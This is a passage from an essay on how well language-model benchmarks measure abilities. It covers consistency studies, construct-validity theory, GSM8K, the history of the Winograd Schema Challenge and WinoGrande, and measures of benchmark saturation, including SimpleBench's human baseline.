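Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) come closest to a replication on newer models in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. They ran 12 kinds of self-consistency test on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 491 concepts from five existing tests. On their scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models scored 0.89 for agreement with their own valid examples and 0.67 for agreement with their own invalid ones. The average of the two is 0.78, the same as the 2025 incoherence score of 0.22 converted to this scale.

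This comparison is only weak evidence of a year without progress, because the two studies used different concepts and prompts, which evidently affect the results a great deal. Both studies tested GPT-4o. It had the worst incoherence score of the nine models in 2025, but in 2026 it came close to perfect agreement on several of the tests that involve examples and properties of concepts.

Some weaknesses persist in newer models. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, and then tried to solve it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 with a standard error of 0.16, which is indistinguishable from chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71.

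Mancoridis and Hitzig also found a reason not to treat consistency as a sign of understanding. More consistent models tended to repeat more mistakes from a collection of physician-confirmed medical errors, even after adjusting for their scores on a standard medical test. This held only between models, and a given model's consistency on a concept didn't predict where it would err. With ten models, one or two could account for much of the relationship. It makes sense, though, that a model that readily approves its own incomplete advice would be both consistent and dangerous.

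Other researchers have found the gap between explaining and applying in different tasks. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) tested whether models could explain how a piece of background information should change a numerical forecast, and then improve the forecast accordingly. The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, did both in 75 per cent of cases. Larger models gave far fewer wrong explanations but still often failed to apply correct ones. No wrong explanation led to a better forecast.

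*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models recognise what a character believes with how well they use that belief to predict or judge behaviour. The gap between the two depended heavily on the test. On SimpleToM, a Llama model recognised 99.4 per cent of mental states but answered only 27.5 per cent of the applied questions correctly. On OpenToM, the gap ranged from slightly below zero to 8.5 percentage points. Interventions recovered part of the lost performance, which suggests that some models had the knowledge but failed to use it unprompted.

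The program that rejects every haiku also has a real counterpart. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, to judge 4,618 definitions from an international standard and versions they had falsified by deleting a phrase or swapping key words. Most of the models caught falsified definitions with high accuracy but also rejected many correct ones, sometimes inventing reasons to do so. The researchers had expected the opposite, that models would recognise the true definitions, which were probably in the training data, and miss subtle falsifications. A test made up only of false definitions would have overstated the models' understanding.

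Some of these rejections may be defensible. For example, the standard defines a hyperparameter only as a variable that sets up a neural network and its training, and a specialist could fairly object that other kinds of model have hyperparameters too. Still, to distinguish expertise from fussiness, a test needs some questions where the right answer is to accept and others where it is to reject.

### Defining an ability by its relations to others

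Keystone sets require someone who can say what the correct interpretation is. This is easy for a haiku, but there is no f\* for "reasoning" that everyone accepts. Psychologists faced the same difficulty with intelligence and personality. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed getting around it with a theory that places an ability in a network of expected relations with other abilities and with observable behaviour. Researchers then check whether test scores show those relations.

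*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) applies this to models. "Nomological network" is Cronbach and Meehl's term for the web of expected relations. In a leading theory of human abilities, reasoning includes narrower tasks such as continuing a number sequence, solving syllogisms and planning several steps ahead. People who reason well should also tend to have good working memory. So a reasoning test should correlate with other reasoning tests and with tests of working memory (convergent validity), but not with tests of abilities the theory treats as unrelated (discriminant validity).

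Freiesleben wants researchers to draw the network before they write any questions. If a model then scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, as some studies suggest happens, either the test or the theory is at fault, and the correlations alone don't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, because machine-learning researchers have little experience validating tests.

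The two automatic measures in the 2025 potemkin study show how such a check works. Both are supposed to reveal poor understanding of concepts, so models that do badly on one should do badly on the other. Across the nine models, the two scores correlate at about −0.5. Nine models are too few to establish that the relation is negative, but there's no sign of the expected positive one. The LessWrong critique pointed out part of this pattern, that models trained to reason at length were more coherent than their predecessors but didn't have lower potemkin rates.

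*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) reports a similar failure for tests of pronouns. Large language models had nearly solved tests in the style of the Winograd Schema Challenge, yet they were less accurate than older, specialised systems on certain types of pronoun in real text. Both kinds of test are meant to measure whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to.

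Networks don't account for a model's exposure to test material during training. If a developer's training data include material from many reasoning tests, the model's scores on all of them may rise together, and the correlations will match the theory's predictions. Correlations are more informative when the model can't have practised at least one of the measures. Freiesleben also acknowledges a difficulty in borrowing the network from human psychology, which is that it assumes abilities go together in models as they do in people. Giving a model a human exam involves a similar assumption about mistakes.

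The psychologist Denny Borsboom objects that correlations, however large, are never enough to show that a test measures an ability. In his view, the ability must exist and differences in it must cause differences in scores. Freiesleben replies that this standard is too demanding for language models, because researchers who study their internal workings have so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition.

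### Kane's chain of assumptions

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, starts from what somebody wants to conclude from a score, rather than from what an ability is, as Cronbach and Meehl do. He requires them to state every assumption the conclusion depends on. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Kane's image of a bridge with several spans, in which one false assumption can undermine the whole inference even if the others are sound. Doubts also add up, so someone who is 90 per cent confident in each of four independent assumptions should be only about 66 per cent confident that all four are true.

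A claim should be weaker when the evidence for its assumptions is poor. Freiesleben and Zezulka show this with ImageNet, a famous test of image recognition. When other researchers rebuilt the test by the original method, models did 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. The scores therefore support the more modest claim that one model is better than another, but not a claim about how often a model will misclassify images in general.

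Few test makers spell out their assumptions in this way. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 tests and found that 53.4 per cent came with any evidence of construct validity, even counting those whose authors merely suggested that the design captured what users wanted. About a third (35.2 per cent) compared results with other tests of similar abilities, the least that Cronbach and Meehl would ask for. A similar share (32.4 per cent) included a human baseline, and 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

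These figures involve considerable judgement. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also covered only papers from leading conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out tests that companies released without peer review. I trust the broad picture more than any particular percentage.

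### The chain applied to GSM8K

GSM8K is a hand-written test of thousands of grade-school arithmetic word problems. In a typical problem, Mia might buy four packs of six pencils and give five away, and the solver must work out how many she has left. Its makers described such problems as useful for studying the informal reasoning ability of language models. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as a worked example of their recommendations, and much of the evidence they cite fits into Kane's chain.

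Kane's chain begins with scoring, which assumes that a mark reflects whether the answer was right. GSM8K compares the model's final number with a recorded one, which is simple and fairly reliable but can still go wrong. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark whose official answer was "$5" and whose grading program rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". A correct final number also doesn't show whether the steps that led to it were right, so a model that made two mistakes that cancelled out would get full marks.

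The next inference is from success on these problems to success on others written the same way. GSM8K's writers worked from a diverse set of starting prompts, people checked the results, and the test is large enough that chance matters little. The main weakness is that the problems may not be independent of a model's training data. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. If a model may have seen the test problems, its published score is therefore a poor estimate of its success on new ones.

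The next step is to generalize to other tests of school arithmetic, with different wording, larger numbers or irrelevant details. A teacher can often skip this step with a child, because few children can solve a problem about Mia's pencils but fail the same problem about Omar's marbles. This again relies on the assumption about F_h, which we can't take for granted with a model. Bean and colleagues recommend testing reworded problems directly. They also warn that AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on it wouldn't predict how a model performs with large numbers.

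Drawing conclusions about reasoning in general from performance on school arithmetic is a bigger step. GSM8K's makers say that its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and the problems also require calculation. They gave their model a calculator to reduce the effect of arithmetic slips, but because the calculator isn't part of the test, scores obtained with and without one aren't comparable. Bean and colleagues suggest accepting an expression such as 4 × 6 − 5 as the answer and letting the grading program work it out. They would also like to know how much reading and how much reasoning each problem demands. They judge GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths questions, but ask for more clarity when people interpret scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

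Someone may also use the score to make a decision, such as which model should tutor eight-year-olds. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat such a decision as an inference with its own conditions, including that the rule for choosing serves its purpose and is fair to different groups. GSM8K provides almost no evidence on either condition; for example, a model could get every answer right but explain its answers in a way that no eight-year-old could follow.

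## The history of one test: the Winograd Schema Challenge

The Winograd Schema Challenge is probably the best documented hand-written test of machine reasoning. Its designers recorded how they wrote the questions and what they expected a pass to show. After AI systems passed, they also recorded why they had changed their minds.

The test is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis on language understanding contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "feared" is replaced with "advocated". The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers seem to rely on what they know about why a council might refuse a permit. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing AI systems on sentences of this kind. On the challenge's official web page, its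 organisers Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz described the task as far beyond the AI of the time.

### How a schema works

Each Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ only in a word or short phrase. Both contain a pronoun that could refer to either of two things, and changing the wording changes which one it refers to. In the trophy schema, "it" refers to the trophy in the "too big" version and to the suitcase in the "too small" version.

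Levesque added conditions to rule out easy routes to the answer. The meaning of the words alone must not exclude one option. If women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, for example, "they" cannot mean the pills. One option also must not occur more often alongside the changed word, as "racecar" does with "fast". Both sentences must sound natural enough that a reader would ideally not notice the ambiguity.

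The pairing blocks any rule that ignores the changed word, including rules that nobody has thought of. For example, a program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will pick the suitcase in both trophy sentences and be right only once. Kocijan and colleagues explain that the designers planned to use one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so such a rule would score 50 per cent on average. But the pairing doesn't protect against a rule that uses the changed word, such as "the thing that needs repairing is usually the roof", so the person writing the sentences has to avoid pairs that such a rule would solve.

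### Three schemas an hour

The designers expected schemas to be easy to write. Levesque's first paper had 18. Ernest Davis added 89, most of them during a month in the summer of 2010, when he worked an hour a day and wrote about three an hour. Contributions from others brought the published collection to 150. Researchers mostly use a version with 285 sentences, or the first 273 of them. In the autumn of 2015, Davis wrote another 60 schemas for a contest, which he has never published.

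Ordinary English was a serious obstacle to writing schemas. One promising attempt began "Tom's books are full of mistakes" and went on to say that some of "them" were quite foolish in one version and quite worthless in the other. Davis had to drop it because people talk about foolish mistakes much more than foolish books. *Failed examples of Winograd Schemas* also describes someone who puts a chair in a doorway to keep the dogs out, "but it was too narrow". Given the geometry, "it" must be the chair, but readers stumble because "narrow" suits a doorway better.

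Some examples still contained such associations. In one, Joe has sold his house and bought a new one, and on Thursday he will be moving out of "it". When Kocijan and colleagues searched Google in 2021, it reported 481,000 results for moving out of "his old house" and two for "his new house". They now think the original conditions were too vague to check. How common a phrase is depends on the text searched, and Google's results vary over time and between users.

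### The 2016 contest

The only contest took place in July 2016 at an AI conference in New York. Nuance Communications, a speech-software company, offered $25,000 to any system that scored at least 90 per cent and came within five points of human performance. The first round had 60 pronoun problems, mostly taken from existing books and articles. In one, a donkey wishes that a wart on its leg would disappear, "and it did". These problems had no twin sentences. Systems that did well would advance to a second round of true schemas.

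The organisers first tested their material on 21 people, who gave the intended answer 91 per cent of the time (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016, *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*). They then selected the problems on which people agreed most reliably.

Four teams entered six systems. The organiser Charlie Ortiz told IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results* that random answers would have scored 44 per cent, less than half because some pronouns had more than two candidates. No system scored above 48 per cent on the day. According to Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, unexpected punctuation in the input files had affected three systems by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China. On corrected files, two of them got 35 of the 60 questions right, which gave the official best score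 of 58 per cent. Someone guessing would do that well only about once in 50 attempts, so these two systems were probably doing better than guessing, but they were far below 90 per cent, and the second round never took place.

The other three teams scored 48, 45 and 32 per cent. Kocijan and colleagues say that these entrants mostly used knowledge-based systems, in which programmers write down facts and rules for the computer to apply. The teams had put in only the knowledge that the published examples required, and their systems did no better than chance on new examples.

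To solve the trophy schema, for example, a programmer might enter a rule that when one thing doesn't fit inside another, either the first is too large or the second is too small. The rule is correct, and it would solve both halves of the schema, every paraphrase the program could parse, and the same puzzle about a quilt and a drawer, but it wouldn't help with a question about a donkey's wart. A system built from a few hundred such rules could pass the whole published test without memorised answers or statistical shortcuts and still contain almost no other knowledge.

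These entries are unusually clear evidence of how published items affect systems, because researchers could inspect the systems directly, whereas they have to infer what a language model learned from its training. The programmers had read the items, which shaped how they built the systems, and the systems could handle only those items.

Work by Arpit Sharma suggests the same conclusion. Kocijan and colleagues report that one of his programs solved 84.2 per cent of the 285 sentences when people prepared the input and supplied the background knowledge by hand. With automatic input processing, the same algorithm solved fewer than half. An earlier system by Sharma and others scored 69 per cent on a selected subset, but only at chance level when other researchers tested it on a different subset.

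Commonsense Reasoning, the group promoting the challenge, offered the contest again in 2018, but the contest did not take place, and Nuance ended its sponsorship. Within two years, language models had reached the score required for the prize.

### From 57 to 90 per cent

A language model can judge how probable any sentence is. To use one on a schema, researchers can replace "it" first with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and take whichever version the model finds more probable. Many of the later systems also had fine-tuning on similar pronoun problems. These are some of the main results on the 273 published sentences:

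| Year | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules that gather evidence from web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | 14 language models combined | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, without fine-tuning | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on a much larger set | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, without fine-tuning | 88.3% |

Human scores on all or part of this set have mostly ranged from 92 to 97 per cent, apart from one unexplained result of 86.5.

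Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) set the November 2019 record in *WinoGrande*. They built a test of that name with about 44,000 Winograd-style questions and used most of them for fine-tuning. This was benchmark-specific optimisation on a large scale, but it explains only part of the gain. BERT had scored 72.2 per cent after fine-tuning on about 1,900 student-written problems. RoBERTa, which has a similar design but more pre-training, scored 83.1 per cent after fine-tuning on the same problems and 90.1 per cent after fine-tuning on the much larger WinoGrande set. So about 11 of the 18 points seem to have come from the better model and seven from the additional fine-tuning.

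Another suspicion is that the test questions were in the models' training data. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to Square One* that GPT-3's included some of them. The student-written problems also contained six near copies of published schemas. But a related test, WNLI, drew its test questions from a collection of schemas that had not been released. The BERT system of May 2019 scored 74.7 per cent on it, and a group of RoBERTa models reached 89.0 per cent that June. These scores slightly overstate the models' ability, because WNLI asks for true or false and always giving the more common answer would score about 65 per cent. Even so, models that had only memorised published schemas would have done much worse on unpublished ones.

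### Switching the names

Trichelair and colleagues had shown three annotators only the clause with the pronoun and the two candidate answers to find the 37 sentences that word association could solve. Those sentences contributed noticeably to GPT-2's score but made little difference to the scores of later models. A RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande scored 89.7 per cent on the full set and 89.5 per cent when Elazar and colleagues left those sentences out.

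Trichelair and colleagues also tested what happened when the two names in a sentence were swapped. In one schema, Emma did not pass the ball to Janie although "she" saw that she was open. Swapping the names changes the correct answer from Emma to Janie. After the swap, 131 of the sentences still made sense. On these, the accuracy of the largest GPT-2 model fell from 67.9 to 61.8 per cent, and that of the combination of 14 language models fell from 63.4 to 53.4 per cent, little better than guessing. A system that understood the sentences would have reversed its answer every time. GPT-2 did so 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Some of the apparent skill of these early models evidently came from a bias towards one name over another.

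### What WinoGrande changed

Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted a test that would be larger and harder to solve by association. They used online workers instead of experts and paid them 40 cents for each pair of sentences. To keep the workers from repeating themselves, they gave each one a randomly chosen how-to article and required them to use a word from it. The workers wrote 77,000 questions, and about 53,000 passed a check by other workers.

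The researchers next looked for patterns that people can't see. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and used it to convert the rest into lists of numbers that represent their content. They then trained 64 simple classifiers on random portions of these lists. If at least three quarters of the classifiers tested on a question got it right, the question became a candidate for removal. After each round of removals, the researchers repeated the process on the remaining questions. A pattern that such simple classifiers could use was unlikely to require common sense. In one pair that the filter caught, a monkey loved the balls and ignored the blocks because he found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. Matching the pleasant word with the thing the monkey loved is enough to solve the pair.

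The final test was much harder for machines but still easy for people, who scored 94.0 per cent. RoBERTa scored 79.1 per cent with all 40,938 practice questions, 58.6 with 640 and 50.4 with 160. Each time the number of practice questions quadrupled, its score rose by between four and nine points. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that RoBERTa would need more than 118,000 practice questions to match people.

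Training on WinoGrande also helped with COPA, a test in which the system chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event. RoBERTa scored 86.4 per cent on COPA after training only on COPA's own examples, and 90.6 per cent when it was trained on WinoGrande first. So at least part of the gain was more than shallow generalisation. But Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that hidden patterns in the older tests might explain some of these improvements, and did not establish how much.

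WinoGrande stayed difficult for less than two years. By 2021 a system called UNICORN, trained on WinoGrande and several other commonsense datasets, had scored 91.3 per cent on it. Kocijan and colleagues think that score reflects little progress in common sense, and they also sharply criticize the questions. One asks whether the tables or the tablecloths "were square" in a sentence about a waiter who can't cover round tables with square tablecloths, so the sentence itself contains the answer.

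The filter also broke up many pairs as a side effect, removing one sentence and keeping the other. By Kocijan and colleagues' count, 56 per cent of the remaining questions had no twin, and so lacked the protection that had made schemas attractive. When Elazar and colleagues retrained RoBERTa, it scored 78.3 per cent on one portion of WinoGrande but only 71.5 per cent on the paired questions within it, which implies about 84 per cent on the unpaired ones.

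### Three corrections

Elazar and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt the progress on Winograd schemas: lax scoring, artefacts (unintended cues in the questions) and what the models learned from large training sets. They tried to correct for each.

They gave a point only if the model got both sentences of a pair right, which lowers the chance level from 50 to 25 per cent. RoBERTa's score on the original test fell from 89.7 to 79.4 per cent, still far above chance. It got 28 of 272 sentences wrong and failed 28 of 136 pairs, so it got exactly one sentence wrong in each failed pair, which means it chose the same noun both times. The word that should have reversed the answer therefore made no difference in about a fifth of the pairs, and the usual scoring gave half marks for those.

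Elazar and colleagues looked for artefacts by removing information needed to solve the sentences. They either deleted the two nouns, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", or kept only the part with the pronoun. The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. On sentence pairs, RoBERTa scored 40.4 per cent without the nouns and 33.9 per cent on the fragments, so it was using cues that don't depend on understanding the sentence.

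It is less clear how much the cues contributed to its normal score. Elazar and colleagues also trained a version of RoBERTa that chose its answers through its original word-prediction mechanism. It did just as well on intact pairs, scoring 80.9 per cent, but scored only 29.8 per cent without the nouns and 22.3 per cent on the fragments, close to chance. Evidently a model could reach about 80 per cent while relying very little on these particular cues.

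The trophy schema was among the pairs that RoBERTa solved in both damaged forms. Its answer can't be guessed from word associations, but it has long been the standard example in articles about the test. Elazar and colleagues found it on three websites, two of which appeared in the version of a web archive that RoBERTa's developers reportedly used. Success on the most famous schema may therefore be some of the weakest evidence in the test.

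The remaining worry was that fine-tuning teaches models the knowledge the test is supposed to measure. One WinoGrande practice question depends on steel being harder than wood. In one of the original schemas, a ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of steel. A model could learn the fact from the practice question and use it to answer the schema, without knowing anything about styrofoam, which replaces steel in the schema's other version.

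Elazar and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning to measure what they had already learned. They replaced the pronoun with the right noun and hid the word that differs between the two sentences of a pair, so the model had to complete "the trophy is too" with "large" or "small". On WinoGrande pairs, the best of six models scored 20.8 per cent, below the chance level of 25. They concluded that all the models performed randomly.

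That claim is too strong. On the original schemas, even without the 37 associative sentences, the best model got 54.8 per cent of pairs right, more than double the 25 per cent expected by chance. Elazar and colleagues discount this result because of the artefacts and trust WinoGrande instead. But WinoGrande deliberately excludes questions that RoBERTa's representations made easy, and some of the remaining questions are badly written. The scores below 25 per cent aren't quite random either. They suggest a fixed preference for one word, since a model that always picks "large" will get half the sentences right but none of the pairs.

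ALBERT, one of the models they tested, went from 17 per cent of WinoGrande pairs to 53 per cent with the first 2,000 practice questions, but 14,000 more added only 11 points. Two thousand questions can't contain much of the world's common sense, so they may instead have taught ALBERT how to apply knowledge it already had, a possibility that Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-3's score is consistent with this, since it reached 77.7 per cent on WinoGrande without fine-tuning, almost as much as RoBERTa had scored with 40,938 practice questions.

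### Hofstadter's warning and the creators' verdict

On 5 February 2011, before any system had come close to passing, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter emailed Davis about the new test. He admired Winograd's sentence but called it "just one type of example among thousands of types". He predicted that the challenge would attract clever engineers, who would find tricks for this narrow problem without getting any closer to understanding.

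Others had similar doubts. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, thought that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the BERT system of May 2019. At a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether a pass alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. But as late as 2016, Ortiz told IEEE Spectrum that a convincing win would demonstrate "a significant amount of commonsense knowledge".

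By the end of 2022 the test's designers had changed their minds. Kocijan and colleagues wrote that Hofstadter and the other sceptics had been right, and that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for showing common sense. The sceptics' objections were on record years before a machine passed the test, so the accusation that the designers raised the standard because a machine had met it is much weaker.

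Hofstadter was less accurate about how machines would pass the test. The narrow tricks he expected resemble the knowledge-based entries of 2016, which failed. The systems that succeeded were built on general language models, and GPT-3 came close to the record with no special training for pronouns.

Kocijan and colleagues drew four lessons. One is to be careful with proxies, because people who propose a challenge rarely give a solid argument that success on it implies the ability people care about. Another is that a machine needn't solve a problem the way people do. The designers had assumed that any system that resolves "it" in the trophy sentence must reason about sizes and containers, as a human reader seems to.

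They also advise that a test cover as much of its subject as possible. Only one of their schemas involved reasoning about what people know of each other's beliefs, and hardly any dealt with crafts or farming. Finally, they see a tension between tests that are easy to mark and tests that settle the question. They considered asking systems to explain their answers but decided against it because nobody knew how to grade explanations. Other researchers later wrote correct and incorrect explanations for the schemas, and as of 2022 the models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation.

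### Does the verdict still hold?

Besides its claim about the test, the verdict included the claim that language models showed little sign of consistent common sense. Kocijan and colleagues supported this second claim with cases such as GPT-3 failing on an example from a 1972 thesis about children's stories. This evidence covers models up to 2022 and is of very little use for judging those of 2026.

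They claim that a pass was weak evidence, regardless of how good later models turn out to be. But they conceded that it was possible, and perhaps even likely, that language models able to solve the published schemas would also solve schemas about subjects missing from the collection. If so, a pass does support a conclusion about new Winograd schemas, and the weak step is inferring common sense from the ability to solve them.

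The unreleased schemas in WNLI support the first step. The evidence about pronouns in ordinary text is mixed. Sakaguchi and colleagues' RoBERTa scored 87.5 per cent on 80 problems of the kind used in 2016, where people scored 92.5. But *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* reported that several families of openly available models, including Llama, OLMo and Mistral, were weak on some natural pronouns. A hybrid system was usually more accurate on both kinds of material.

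Among newer models, *WinoWhat* (2025), which also tested paraphrased WinoGrande questions, lists scores on the original questions of 87.5 per cent for GPT-4, 83.7 for Google's Gemma 2 and 80.2 for the largest Llama 2 model. With only a few examples and no fine-tuning, GPT-4 achieved, or nearly achieved, what had seemed in 2019 to require over 100,000 practice questions. Some of this may be due to earlier exposure to the answers, because researchers often report results on a part of WinoGrande whose answers are public. Comparable scores for the frontier models of 2025 and 2026 are scarce, and they would have little room to differ because GPT-4 was already within seven points of the human score.

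Other commonsense questions still separate the models. On the *BrainBench* questions that tempt people into a naive physical error, GPT-4o scored 40 per cent and the 2026 model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93. On questions with an unstated physical constraint, Opus had the best score at 73 per cent and GPT-4o Mini got none right. But on questions about negation and exceptions, GPT-5.4 with extended thinking had the lowest score, 47 per cent, and the older GPT-4o Mini had the highest, 73. These percentages are rough because each category has only about five questions, but the 53-point gap on physical errors is unlikely to be due to chance.

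These results make the creators' pessimism about machines look dated, at least for everyday physics. They also show that the original test can now add little to the argument. RoBERTa scored 90.1 per cent on it in 2019, so even a perfect successor could score less than ten points higher, however much more capable it was.

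## Surveys of saturation, and tests whose items are kept secret

AI systems reached 90 per cent on the published Winograd schemas in 2019, and on WinoGrande, the harder replacement, by 2021. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) checked how many widely used tests have become saturated in this way, and which features were associated with lasting longer. One of those features was whether the questions were kept secret. Secrecy is a common remedy for exposure, because a model can't have memorised questions that its developer never had.

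### Sixty tests and one index

Akhtar and colleagues started with 61 official reports on new models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between 2022 and 2025. These reports used 190 tests. The researchers kept the tests that appeared in at least five reports, used only text, and had clear scoring rules and a reasonably current leaderboard. They added two from much-cited papers and some others, such as tests in several languages, to fill gaps, for a total of 60. Most are tests that developers like to quote, so developers have probably prepared for them more than for an average test.

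To measure saturation, the researchers compared the best score on each test, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. They asked whether the gap was large compared with the error expected from a test of n items:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when the gap is much larger. The formula uses √n where a textbook would use n, so 10,000 items count as 100. The researchers chose this because some tests in the study have a few dozen items and others have hundreds of thousands, and with the full count the largest tests would have had almost no error.

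Suppose the best model scores 95 per cent on a test of 10,000 items and the fifth best scores 93. The two variance terms, 0.0475 and 0.0651, add up to 0.1126. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives an error of 0.034. The gap of 0.02 is about 0.6 times the error, so the index is exp(−0.6²), or about 0.70, which is just high enough for the test to count as highly saturated in the study. If all 10,000 items counted, the gap would be about six times the error and the index would be practically zero.

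By this measure, 29 of the 60 tests were highly saturated, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. But the count depends on using the square root of the number of items, which is a judgement call. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number instead, only 18.3 per cent of the tests kept their place among the five saturation bands. The order of the tests changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore better for ranking tests by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

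### Age and size

Among tests less than two years old, 42.9 per cent were highly saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old, but this difference was not statistically significant by itself. In a regression that included all the features, age and the number of items had the most consistent relationships with saturation. Popularity, measured by citations, had no clear relationship with saturation once the researchers controlled for age.

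The result for size follows partly from the formula, which includes the number of items. On a test with 625 items, the same scores of 95 and 93 per cent would give an index of about 0.91 instead of 0.70. Larger tests separate models more finely, so the advice to write more items is sound, but we could have predicted this result without looking at leaderboards.

A test's age is also hard to interpret. An older test has had more time to leak, and developers have had more time to prepare for it. Models have also become much more capable since its release, which would saturate it even if nobody had trained on anything like it.

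### Secrecy and authorship

Akhtar and colleagues found that public and secret tests were about equally saturated, and they conclude that hiding the test data doesn't prevent saturation. But they had 56 public tests and only four secret ones. If two of the four were saturated, the true rate for secret tests could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent. Even if secrecy halved the rate of saturation, a sample of four would contain two or more saturated tests about a quarter of the time.

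Even with 400 secret tests, the comparison wouldn't show whether secrecy works. Hiding questions is meant to ensure that a high score reflects real ability, so a secret test will still saturate once several models can really do the task. A better check is to compare a model's score on hidden questions with its score on public questions of the same kind.

Tests written or selected by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones. The crowdsourced tests were also older on average, so the raw comparison can't show whether authorship or age explains the difference. The researchers report that expert tests were less saturated at comparable ages too, and give ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as examples that had resisted saturation. But experts also tend to write harder questions, and in recent years they have often discarded the ones that models could answer. Scores on such a test start lower and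 have to rise further before it saturates, whatever the quality of its questions.

ARC-AGI has since become saturated. On ARC Prize's *Results* page in late November 2026, the five best entries for its second version scored between 93.8 and 95.8 per cent. With 120 hidden tasks, these scores give a saturation index of about 0.96.

### Why the index can't show mastery

Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as requiring scores that are close together and near the test's ceiling. But they take the best observed score as the ceiling, so their index measures only closeness. Five models guessing at random on a four-option test would all score about 25 per cent, and the index would be close to 1. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, had an index of 0.99 although the top models scored only about 79 per cent. MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, had an index of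 0.92 with scores of 98 and 99.

Akhtar and colleagues recognise this and call saturation neutral. On MATH-500, which other researchers have found to be contaminated, the leading models may have mastered the mathematics, or they may all have trained on the problems. Either would produce the same five scores. On a test where scores are stuck at 79 per cent, the models may share a weakness, or the remaining questions may be faulty. Choosing between these explanations requires checking the questions and the models' training data.

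### SimpleBench

SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning with 213 multiple-choice questions. Each has six options, so guessing would score 17 per cent. The questions cover space and time, social situations, and trick questions, which its creators call linguistic adversarial robustness. In an invented example, Omar puts six grapes on a plate, eats two, adds three, and turns the plate upside down to read the maker's name before setting it on the table. How many grapes are on the plate? Someone who only does the arithmetic will say seven, but the answer is zero because the grapes fell off when Omar turned the plate over.

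The makers have published some of the questions and withhold the rest. Even if the headline score includes the published ones, memorising them can't raise it by much unless there are a lot of them, because every ten questions are worth 4.7 points.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, scored 41.7 per cent on SimpleBench, the best of the first 13 models. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4 per cent. In June 2026, a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko recorded a score of 81.9 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable. These scores were all below the human baseline of 83.7 per cent, as the title of SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* implies, but that title is now out of date. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's summary of the leaderboard on 8 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 per cent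 and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5, both above the baseline.

The baseline comes from nine people. According to Tabbit, each answered 25 randomly chosen questions, for 225 answers. Even if every answer is treated as independent, the margin of error is about five points either way, so the best models are roughly level with this group and may or may not be ahead. The participants were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, so they don't represent the general population.

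The 225 answers were spread over 213 questions, so each question got about one answer on average. When that answer differed from the official one, the data don't show whether the person fell for the trick or the question was bad. Some of the missing 16 per cent may come from questions that no sensible person would answer as the makers did.

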